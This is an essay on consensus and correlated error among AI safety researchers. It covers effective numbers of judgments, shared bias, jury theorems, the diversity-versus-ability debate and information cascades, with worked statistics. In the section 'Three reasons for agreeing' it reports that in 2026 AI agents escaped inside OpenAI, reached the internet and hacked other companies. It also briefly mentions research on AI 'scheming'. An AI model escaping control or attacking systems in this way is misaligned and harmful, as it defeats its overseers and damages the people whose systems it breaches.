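# Consensus and Correlated Error Among AI Safety Researchers

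## How AI safety researchers form shared views, and why independence matters

AI safety research is the effort to prevent and limit harm from artificial intelligence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) distinguishes this broad effort, which includes technical controls, company procedures and government standards, from *alignment*, the narrower technical problem of keeping the aims and behaviour of highly capable systems compatible with human values. Many people who work on either think that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and some think this could happen within a few years. They form these views largely among themselves. They read the same forums, meet at the same workshops and often get funding from the same donors.

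How much we can learn from agreement among AI safety researchers depends on how independent their judgments are. Judgments are *independent* when one person's error does not help predict another's. People have *correlated errors* when they tend to be wrong in the same direction, and each additional opinion then adds less information than it seems to. Forty researchers who give the same answer may provide as much information as forty independent judges, or only as much as three. This equivalent number of independent judges is the *effective number of judgments*. Whether AI safety researchers' errors are correlated, and how strongly, is an empirical question that can't be settled just by pointing out that they know one another.

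### The field and its views

According to Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies and non-profit institutes now do much of the work that universities might once have done. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety teams. The institutes include Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which evaluates the most advanced models. Academics work at places such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, and some researchers work alone on grants. People and projects move between these organisations. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose founder, Paul Christiano, came from OpenAI and went on to lead safety at the American government's centre.

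AI safety researchers disagree mostly about timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some broad level of ability), the probability of catastrophe and which research to pursue. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expected AI to match an AI company's employees at research sometime in 2027. Wennerberg also quotes two estimates of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave perhaps a 20% chance that, within a single year, misaligned AI would end normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war. The two estimates sound alike but are for different events, as is common with estimates of this kind.

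When researchers expect advanced AI to arrive affects what they choose to work on. They might study the internal workings of neural networks, test models for dangerous abilities, or leave research to campaign for a halt. *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a book that takes years to write. On Ord's forecast, there is about a one-in-five chance that it would appear too late to matter, so the book keeps most of its expected value. Someone who felt sure that advanced AI would arrive in 2028 would never start it. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger dispute, and the arrival date of advanced AI is a crux for many plans. If researchers share an error about the date, that error will affect what they all work on.

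### How views travel

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the community's ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It opens with a hypothetical student who joins a university group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and ends up building language models at a technology company. The example shows how one set of ideas can reach a person at every stage of a career.

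The central forum is LessWrong, which grew out of the "rationalist" movement for clearer thinking. It has a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where newcomers must first earn the trust of existing members. Mentoring programmes do something similar in person. The best known is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with established ones. Its applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Much of the field's money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Researchers rely less on conferences to learn of new results than those in other sciences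 do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months, so results tend to appear first as preprints and posts. Survey organisers also ask researchers for their forecasts and publish the medians, which respondents to the next survey may well have read.

Influential reports spread most widely, and they can lose their qualifications as they spread. *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid takeover by AI. In the comments under *Broad timelines*, one of the scenario's writers explains that the year in the title was the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when writing began. By the time the scenario was published, his median had moved to 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2031. A reader who remembers only the title has therefore absorbed a date earlier than either man's best guess at the time.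 Any change in a judgment that comes from learning others' judgments counts as *social influence*, whether or not those judgments were conveyed accurately.

### Galton's ox

The standard case for trusting a crowd comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors competed for prizes by guessing how much a fat ox would weigh as dressed meat. The statistician Francis Galton ranked 787 of the guesses after discarding 13 defective or illegible cards. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198, but both numbers were slightly wrong. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used the archive to correct the median to 1,208 pounds and the true weight to 1,197, which was also the mean guess. Individual guesses were much less accurate. A quarter were 1,162 pounds or less, and another quarter were 1,236 or more.

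*Aggregation* means combining many judgments into one, for instance by taking the mean or the median. We can treat each guess as the true weight plus two errors, one particular to the guesser and one that everybody shares. Aggregation helps because the personal errors go in different directions, so averaging hundreds of guesses largely cancels them. The common error, called the *shared bias*, goes in the same direction in every guess, so averaging doesn't reduce it, however many guesses there are. The median doesn't remove it either. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) points out that a few absurd guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have moved Galton's median, but a shared bias shifts the middle guess along with all the others.

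Errors also cancel only if the guessers don't influence one another. Karl Pearson, in *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of his biography of Galton, quotes Galton's remark that the judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory". If a respected butcher had stood at the gate announcing 1,300 pounds, many visitors would have moved their guesses towards his. The guesses would have been closer together, and so looked more certain, but their average would have been further from the ox's true weight.

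The guesses of the ox's weight had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. With 787 independent errors of that size, chance alone would move the average only about two pounds from its expected value. That explains why the average was precise, but not why it was close to the ox's true weight rather than, say, forty pounds off. For that, the visitors as a group needed to have almost no shared bias. In a reply to Galton the same year, *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, Perry-Coste (1907) suspected that the great majority of competitors were butchers, farmers and other cattle men, who judged the meat on living animals as part of their business. Their years of feedback from that work may explain why they had so little shared bias.

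Crowds without that training can do much worse. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) reports that the crowd's combined forecast had an average error of about 20% when combined using the mean and 19% using the median. Small crowds may account for some of this error, but changing the aggregation method made almost no difference.

### Three reasons for agreeing

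Galton's article gives the weight of his ox as 1,198 pounds, which is off by one pound. His memoirs, James Surowiecki's popular book *The Wisdom of Crowds* and Dietrich and List's 2026 paper all give the same wrong figure because they repeat the article's.

Agreement can come from copying, from each person examining good evidence, or from a shared bias. AI safety has an example of each.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a retrospective on the book of the same name, link to separate accounts by OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, and note that the public learned only in August how much worse things were than the first announcements implied. The developer, the victim and the outside evaluator have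 different vantage points and interests, so where their accounts agree, the agreement is strong evidence. A researcher who read all three before concluding that agents can escape has done some checking, while one who picked up the same correct conclusion from a forum thread adds almost no independent evidence for it.

In *The problem of graceful deference*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen admits to having copied another researcher's choice of topic. In 2016 he was working on decision theory, the theory of rational choice, as a route to safe AI. When asked why, he would give an argument about the design of stable agents. He now wishes he had answered, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the field's most influential early thinker. Benson-Tilsen thinks that many people followed Yudkowsky into technical work and neglected the task of persuading the world not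 to build dangerous AI, and he calls the outcome a "distributed correlated failure". This is one participant's reading of history, and whether persuasion would have worked better is open to dispute, but his account of his own motives is harder to dismiss.

*Deference* means adopting a view because someone else holds it, without having checked the reasons. An *independent impression* is what a person would believe if they gave no weight to the fact that others believe it. Real cases often fall in between. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives model statements from imagined speakers. One speaker simply adopts the forecast of the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Another has put their own numbers into an existing forecasting framework after half an hour's thought, without knowing whether they accept its assumptions. The second speaker's numbers are their own, but any flaw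 in the framework affects everyone who uses it. If people follow earlier choices whatever their own evidence says, the result is an *information cascade*, in which widespread agreement may rest on the opinions of the first few people.

The clearest example of shared bias so far is that most groups of forecasters underestimated recent AI progress, which critics of the field may not expect. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored various groups' forecasts against 18 months of events. *Superforecasters* (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts), AI experts, the general public and Todd himself all expected too little progress. Only the company leaders expected too much, and only slightly. Groups this different are unlikely to have copied all their numbers from one another, though some copying is possible. Averaging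 the low forecasts would still have given a forecast that was too low.

Others suspect a bias in the opposite direction. Transformer quotes researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues aims of its own. A small set of overlapping authors, most of whom already expected very powerful AI soon, wrote most of these papers, and people who fear something may see it in ambiguous behaviour. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the findings are wrong. Replications by researchers with different expectations would be a better test, but they seem to be scarce. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with such a small sample the true share could still be as high as 28%.

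Researchers would give similar answers to a survey whether they had examined the evidence, copied others or shared a bias. Asking for their reasons helps less than one might hope, because someone can give a sound argument that isn't their main reason. Benson-Tilsen's argument about stable agents, for example, was by his account true and useful, but it was not the main reason he was doing the work.

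### What discussion buys, and why its errors are hard to see

Researchers still need to talk to each other. A colleague can spot a broken experiment in an afternoon, and people need to combine the evidence they each hold. Nobody can become an expert on every question that bears on AI risk, so some deference is unavoidable, as Benson-Tilsen himself insists. Shared assumptions also save time. *aog's Shortform* observes that specialists need places where they can work out the details of a method without first defending the whole approach, and favours having several such circles with different starting points. Some protective measures, such as a common safety standard, work only once many people agree to adopt them.

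Worry about AI also extends beyond one social circle. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher. This counts against the idea that the concern is purely a product of the forums. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since academics can read the same arguments and share the same blind spots.

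Forums that spread corrections to everyone also spread mistakes. Science ordinarily deals with this by moving slowly. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) defends science's strict rules of evidence as a way for people with different starting assumptions to reach agreement, but she also points out how long this can take. Svante Arrhenius estimated global warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, probably about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. If AI develops as fast as many researchers expect, they will have to act on judgments that have not been through that process.

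Plymouth's butchers found out quickly when they had misjudged an animal, and in which direction. Researchers get little such feedback on long-range questions about AI. Shlegeris, for example, gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe within a year. If the year passed without one, he could still have been right, since he gave that outcome an 80% chance. Someone who had said 2% would have given it 98%, so the uneventful year would favour the lower estimate by only 98 to 80, which is weak evidence. If the catastrophe did happen, there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts. Researchers cannot settle the question by experiment either because, as Navaie says, no one can ethically test a system to failure when the failure might destroy civilisation. Research priorities are even harder to check, because nobody sees what the neglected projects would have produced.

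Shorter-term forecasts can be checked against events. Todd could compare what he wrote in March 2025 with what AI systems could do in October 2026, and he learned that he had been too cautious. But we can't tell from someone's low guess about the pace of progress whether their estimate of the risk of catastrophe is too low or too high. Researchers mostly have to check that estimate against one another's, and if they share a bias, the comparison will falsely reassure them.

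## The mathematics of averaging judgments that share errors

The average judgment of forty researchers can be no more accurate than that of three independent ones, even if none of the forty copies another. This happens when the correlation between their errors is about 0.32. (Correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that rise and fall together exactly.) A short derivation gives this result and shows why recruiting more people soon stops helping.

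### The effective number of judgments

Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, each with some random error. The *variance* of an error, σ², is its average squared distance from its expected value, and its square root σ is the standard deviation. Assume that all the errors have the same variance and that every pair has the same correlation r, and therefore the covariance rσ². To find the variance of the sum of the errors, we add the n variances and the covariances of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

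variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²

The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is smaller by a factor of n²:

variance of the average = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n = rσ² + (1 − r)σ² / n

A bigger group shrinks (1 − r)σ²/n towards zero but leaves rσ² untouched. The average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. If we set this equal to the variance above and solve for m, we get

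effective number of judgments = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If the errors of n forecasters have equal variance and pairwise correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. With r = 0.3, ten forecasters are worth about 2.7 independent ones, and 100 are worth about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Ceiling |
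|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows the general result that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The paper models sources whose errors have a joint distribution, with special attention to the normal case, and calls the upper bounds "remarkably low".

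Even a small correlation between errors can make a large crowd's average much less reliable. If the errors of Plymouth's 787 guessers had been correlated at only 0.05, chance would have moved their average by about 14 pounds instead of two.

Correlations between real experts tend to be much higher than that. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collect figures of 0.82 to 0.96 for economic models, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, all from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, the thirteen are equivalent to 1.6 independent judges. But the formula needs the correlation between their *errors*. Competent forecasters will all predict more pages in good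 years and fewer in bad ones, so their forecasts will be correlated even if their errors are unrelated. The figure of 1.6 is therefore probably too low.

Experts' judgments can be correlated even when they look at different things. Broomell and Budescu treat each judgment as a weighted average of several cues, plus noise. If two experts each rely on a single, different cue and add no noise, their judgments are exactly as correlated as the two cues. Noise lowers the correlation, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the judgments are good, since a group of careless judges would also have one.

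Shared errors move all the estimates together, so the spread of opinions doesn't reveal them. On average, the variance we observe within the group is only (1 − r)σ². Suppose each of our 100 forecasters estimates the date of some event with a standard error of ten years, and r = 0.3. Someone who calculated the standard error of the average from the spread of the forecasts, using the textbook formula for independent data, would get 0.8 years, but the true figure is 5.5 years.

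### Shared bias survives averaging

If B is the bias that everybody shares on a single question, then

average estimate = truth + B + average personal error

B comes through whole, however many people take part, because the average of n copies of B is B.

Over many questions, the shared bias may be positive on some and negative on others. Its variation from question to question is what produces the correlation between people's errors. It may also lean in one direction overall, by an amount b. The expected squared error of the average is then

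b² + rσ² + (1 − r)σ² / n

If our 100 forecasters also have a consistent bias of five years toward early dates, the root mean square error of their average is about 7.5 years. Increasing their number to a million would reduce it only to 7.4. Removing the correlation between the errors of the original 100 would reduce it to 5.1 years, and no further gain in independence could bring it below five. On a one-off question, such as when AI will first match human researchers, nobody can tell from the forecasts alone whether the group has a consistent bias or happens to share an error on that question.

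### The diversity prediction theorem

The economist Scott Page popularised an equation that relates a group's accuracy to its disagreement:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Here the variance is the average squared deviation of the estimates from the group mean. The equation can be proved by writing each person's error as their estimate's deviation from the group mean plus the group mean's deviation from the truth. Squaring and averaging gives the averages of the two squared deviations and a cross term, which vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that this is Pythagoras's theorem in n dimensions.

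Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and their estimates are 6, 8 and 13. The average estimate is 9. Their squared errors are 16, 4 and 9, which average 9.67, and the variance of their estimates is 8.67. The difference is 1, which is the squared error of the average estimate. The three then discuss their estimates and revise them to 8, 9 and 10. Each estimate is now closer to the truth, and the average squared error has fallen to 1.67. But the variance has fallen by the same amount, to 0.67, so the average estimate is still 9, with a squared error of 1.

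Each of the three was right to find the discussion useful, but an outsider who sees only the final estimates is worse off. The discussion narrowed the range from 6 to 13, with the truth well inside it, to 8 to 10, with the truth at its edge. Laboratory groups often narrow their estimates in this way.

Adding diversity does not necessarily reduce the error of the average. The equation is an identity, true of any set of numbers, and changing the estimates generally changes both quantities on the right. If the person at 8 moves to 2, the estimates become 2, 9 and 10. The variance rises from 0.67 to 12.67, but the average squared error rises more, from 1.67 to 21.67, so the squared error of the average goes from 1 to 9. Romaniega points out that Page made this mistake in a lecture, saying that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity is small. Page got it right in a later book, and warned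 that choosing people for maximum diversity makes even less sense than choosing them for accuracy alone.

Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined whether diversity and accuracy go together in practice, using the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey of professional economists, which goes back to 1968. In forecasts of gross domestic product, more disagreement went with a larger error in the average. The rank correlations were 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four. Probably some quarters are harder to forecast, which increases both the disagreement and the error. Disagreement among experts can therefore be a useful warning, but these results do not justify treating agreement as a guarantee of accuracy.

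### When a crowd beats its members

Reia and Fontanari also found that, across 8,650 sets of economists' forecasts, the average beat most of the individual economists 66.8% of the time and all of them 1.7% of the time. When they simulated forecasters whose estimates had the same spread but were independent and centred on the truth, the average beat most of them 99.8% of the time. In 85% of the real sets, the average was further from the truth than the average of such simulated forecasters would plausibly have been.

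Reia and Fontanari conclude that the economists were biased. But their test assumes independent errors, so it can't distinguish a consistent bias from correlated errors. By a rough calculation, a correlation of about 0.75 between the economists' errors would produce that many failures in groups of 37, the average size in the GDP surveys, without any bias. Whether the cause is bias or correlation hardly matters to someone deciding how far to trust the average.

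One paper's subtitle calls the wisdom of crowds "much ado about nothing", which goes a little far. A few wild guesses can make the average less accurate than most of the group. In one survey of 39 economists, four submitted estimates that were far off, and 85% of the economists beat the average. The median can't fail like this, since it is always at least as close to the truth as half the group. But with either the average or the median, the crowd's practical advantage over a single economist was small. According to *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, an economist picked at random from the same survey had an expected error of about 22%, against about 20% for the crowd.

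Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, set a lower bar. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its judgments has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of one member picked at random, where the draw may favour the more skilled. Crowds clear this bar almost always, even biased ones. The reason is easy to see when all members are alike. One member's expected squared error is b² + σ², and the average improves on it by

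σ²(1 − r)(1 − 1/n)

The bias cancels out of the comparison because the individual and the crowd share it. The gain from averaging disappears only if r = 1, when everyone makes the same error. Where members differ in skill, a single expert can do better than the crowd, but only if we can reliably identify that expert in advance. Averaging is therefore usually the better choice, though the result may still be poor. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports-betting experiment in which the crowd was biased and not especially accurate but still beat its members.

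Their condition also shows whom to add to a group. If a forecaster with a standard error of 10 is paired with an equally good colleague, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their average is 90, hardly better than the 100 of either alone. With a weaker colleague, whose standard error is 12 but whose errors are unrelated to the first forecaster's, the variance falls to 61. Negative correlation would be better still, since one person's overestimates would offset the other's underestimates. Large groups can't have much negative correlation, though, because a variance can't be negative. This means r can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.01 for 100 people.

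### Majorities and misleading evidence

For yes-or-no questions, the classic result is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter has the same probability p of being right, with p above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently. Then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If p = 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

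The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never meet may still have heard the same witnesses or learned the same methods, and that these common causes correlate their votes. The votes may well be independent once we hold the common causes fixed. But the theorem then requires p to exceed one half for every body of evidence, including misleading evidence, which is the kind that makes most people wrong.

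*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as such a jury grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. In the paper's example, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to read the evidence as an ideal observer would, but an ideal observer would also convict. Suppose the evidence has a 90% chance of not being misleading and each juror has a 60% chance of reading it correctly. A majority of 101 jurors is then right about 88% of the time, and no jury, however large, gets above 90%. When the evidence is misleading, adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely, since one juror is wrong 60% of the time and a majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

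Opinion leaders can do similar damage. Suppose everyone, including the leader, has a 60% chance of being right when judging alone, and each of the others has a 20% chance of copying the leader. When the leader is wrong, a follower is right only if they don't copy and also judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. That is below one half, so the majority of a large crowd will almost certainly be wrong too. The majority of a million people is therefore right 60% of the time, no more often than the leader alone. If the chance of copying were below one in six, the majority's chance of being right would still approach 100% as the crowd grew.

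### Can diversity beat ability?

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim for diversity in groups that search for a solution together. In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a ring, each with a random value, and the task is to find the highest. Each problem solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. It tries its steps in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher point, and stops when none does. The next member of the group then starts from that point. Hong and Page compared the ten best of the 6,840 possible solvers with ten picked at random, and the random ten usually did better. They argued that the best solvers resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places. They added a theorem, and Page summed up the work as "diversity trumps ability".

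The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem is close to a restatement of its assumptions. It assumes that no single solver always finds the best solution, that wherever one solver gets stuck another can improve, and that several copies of a solver do no better than one. It follows that a group containing every type of solver must succeed and that a group of copies of the best solver must sometimes fail. Thompson illustrates the proof by rolling a die to choose among six types of solver. Fifty rolls will very probably produce all six types, while ten thousand will produce at least fifty copies of the best type, so the best fifty solvers are all identical. An employer choosing among six applicants can't hire copies of the best one. Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published, but it no longer works if no two solutions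 have the same value.

She objected that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness. She reran it with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the median random group. But that measure is crude. It compares the lists position by position, so the steps 1, 2, 3 and the steps 3, 1, 2 count as completely different. Her result may be evidence against the measure as much as against diversity.

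A reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts that her discussion of randomness has considerable value. The objection that the theorem is trivial is weaker than it sounds, since every theorem's conclusion is contained in its premises. The more important question is whether the premises hold, and small changes to them can reverse the result. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reran the model on landscapes of varying randomness. Diversity had the advantage on random landscapes, where experience at one point is no guide to the next, but not on more orderly ones, and they warn against reading the result too broadly. Romaniega proved an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", by letting solvers undo each other's moves and letting one member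 of the diverse group make one mistake. The model still has defenders. Landemore and Sakai (2024), in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, reviewed its many variants and found general support for including diverse participants, and a case for bringing experts back in certain contexts. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have been too quick to call the theorem irrelevant to real democracies.

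For AI safety researchers, the most important premise of Hong and Page's model may be that everyone in the group recognises a better answer when they see one. People looking for a bug in an experiment come close to meeting this premise, because once somebody finds the bug, the others can check it. But if one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 20%, the group has no way to tell which estimate is better. The model therefore gives some reason to want varied approaches in technical research, but we can infer very little from it about whether a varied panel would forecast better.

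### When people share good evidence

Judgments with correlated errors can still be accurate. Suppose a hundred people read the same instrument, which has a standard error of 1. They all report the same number, so the correlation between their errors is 1 and together they provide only as much information as one judge. Yet their answer is as accurate as the average of a hundred independent guesses with a standard error of 10 each. It would be foolish to have them guess without the instrument just to make their errors independent. Agreement among researchers who have all read the same excellent study is healthy for the same reason.

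Counting the researchers who agree can overstate the evidence when they rely on the same data. Suppose ten researchers start with even odds on a hypothesis and then read the same experiment, whose result is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Each correctly arrives at 80%. A reader who treats these as ten independent findings will multiply the odds by 4 ten times and get more than a million to one. The correct odds are still 4 to 1, because the other nine researchers add no evidence to the first. If an eleventh researcher then gets an equally strong result from a separate experiment with independent errors, the odds rise to 16 to 1.

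## Models of how beliefs spread through a group

A hundred people can each hold a separate piece of evidence and still act, as a group, on only two or three of those pieces, even if nobody is careless or eager to fit in. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen, using a model simple enough to work through by hand.

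### An information cascade, step by step

Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt a new research method, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person first runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three, and the errors in the tests are independent. People see what everyone before them chose, but not the earlier test results. Anyone who finds the two possibilities equally likely tosses a coin.

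The first person follows her test. If she adopts the method, the second person can infer that her test was favourable. He adopts it too if his own test was favourable. If it was unfavourable, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Now suppose that both have adopted the method and the third person's test is unfavourable. The first adoption favours the method by 2 to 1, since a favourable test is twice as likely if the method is good. The second adoption is weaker evidence because the coin may have decided it. Having seen the first adoption, the second person adopts with probability 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6 if the method is good and 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 if it is bad, so his adoption favours the method by only 5 to 4. Together, the two adoptions give odds of 2/1 × 5/4, or 5 to 2. The third person's unfavourable test halves these to 5 to 4, a 56% chance that the method is good, so she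 should adopt it despite her own test.

The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted the method whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same odds of 5 to 2 and adopts the method too, as does everyone after him, a pattern called an information cascade.

After two people have chosen, there is a 5/9 chance that a cascade towards the right answer has begun and a 2/9 chance that one has begun towards the wrong answer. In the remaining 2/9 of cases, the two have made opposite choices and the process starts again with the third person. Right cascades are therefore 2.5 times as likely as wrong ones, so the group ends up in a wrong one with probability 2/7, or about 29%.

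If 101 people ran the same tests and voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong only about three times in 10,000. Even with three independent voters, the majority would be right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for a cascade of a million people. Better tests would make wrong cascades less common, but if each test were right nine times in ten, 6% of cascades would still be wrong.

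Everyone who joins a cascade does at least as well as they would by relying on their own test, but they don't pass their evidence on to the people behind them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman compares this to a public goods problem. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a survey of the field, he reports that laboratory groups largely behave as the model predicts, although individuals do not always reason as it assumes.

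### How well the model fits AI safety

In the model, each person acts once, in a fixed order, and others see the choice but not the reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider a version in which people can see earlier test results. Each result then remains visible even when the person who obtained it acts against it, so enough contrary results will eventually reverse the group's choice.

Forum posts come closer to this open version because authors usually give their reasons and readers can check them. A reader who skims or goes by upvotes sees little more than the conclusion, though, and no reader sees the doubts that people don't post.

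A cascade is less likely when people publish probabilities. The second person in the example tosses a coin only because he must either adopt or reject. If he could announce a probability, he would say 50% after two conflicting tests and 80% after two favourable ones, and the third person could work out his test result. Eyster and Rabin (2010) point out that when actions reveal beliefs this precisely, fully rational people don't settle on the wrong answer in the long run. Real forecasts reveal less, because many are rounded and many mix the forecaster's own evidence with other people's views in proportions that nobody else knows.

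Career choices fit the model best. A young researcher picks one topic out of a few, and others can see the choice, but the reasons often stay private or are passed on inaccurately. Benson-Tilsen's move into decision theory is an example. Here too, if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else rationally copies, which can limit the whole group to that person's accuracy. Later people would do better if the leader were slightly less accurate than they are, because the second person would then follow their own evidence and reveal it to the rest.

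But people may also crowd into a topic because that is where the grants, mentors and colleagues are. The cascade model excludes these benefits because it assumes that each person's payoff depends only on whether the method is good. So a crowded topic is not in itself evidence of a cascade.

An early mistake can persist even though researchers post, publish and change jobs for years and new evidence keeps reaching them. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) models a group whose members each receive new private evidence in every period and see everyone's latest choice. They all learn the truth eventually, but very slowly. If the evidence is normally distributed, any number of people who see one another's choices but not one another's evidence learn more slowly, in the long run, than four people who share their evidence. Once a wrong consensus has formed, each person sees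 the others sticking to it and takes that as a reason to stay, so it can last long after everyone's own evidence points the other way. This result also requires a limited set of options, so it bears more on what people work on than on the probabilities they publish.

### Why cascades are fragile

A cascade of a million people rests on no more evidence than a cascade of three. In the worked example, the odds in favour of the method stay at 5 to 2 however many people adopt it, and someone with an unfavourable test still adopts it at odds of 5 to 4. That person will reject the method if public evidence counts against it by slightly more than 5 to 4, which is weaker than a single private test (2 to 1). People's choices then depend on their tests again, and the group resumes learning. A latecomer can also break the cascade with a private test that is right more than five times in seven.

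Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much a little public evidence helps when private tests are right three times in four. Without public evidence, the group is in the correct cascade by the thousandth person 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if an average of one extra test result becomes public, and to 98% with an average of ten. They give a possible real example from a New Mexico village, where a new variety of maize yielded three times as much as the old one. The share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse.

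Agreement that comes from money or social pressure, by contrast, gets harder to break as more people join, because each of them adds to the reward for joining or the penalty for leaving. How quickly a field's members change their minds after mildly surprising news becomes public is therefore some evidence about why they agreed.

Rational cascades also cannot explain overconfidence. Everyone in the example knows that the public odds are 5 to 2, so they are 71% confident in the method, and they are right 71% of the time. Eyster and Rabin show that this holds generally. If fully rational people settle on the wrong answer 40% of the time, their average confidence cannot exceed 60%. If a field's members are often very confident and often wrong, they must be making some mistake in their reasoning.

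### Counting the same evidence twice

One possible mechanism is *double counting*, treating someone else's conclusion as new evidence when it rests on evidence one already has. Suppose Alice wants to know whether AI will match people at nearly all mental work within 20 years. She starts at even odds, reads the available material and concludes that it favours "yes" by 3 to 1, which puts her at 75%. Bob reads mostly the same material and also arrives at 75%. When he learns that Alice agrees, he treats her view as independent evidence and multiplies his odds by 3 again, which takes him to 9 to 1, or 90%.

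If Alice makes the same mistake with Bob's new opinion, she multiplies her 3 to 1 by his 9 to 1 and reaches 96%. One more round takes Bob above 99%. Neither has read anything new, and the evidence still supports 75%. Alice's agreement suggests that Bob hasn't misread the sources, but it is much weaker evidence than a second set of sources would be. The risk is greatest where people have little raw evidence and discuss at length how to interpret it, as they generally do with long-range questions about AI.

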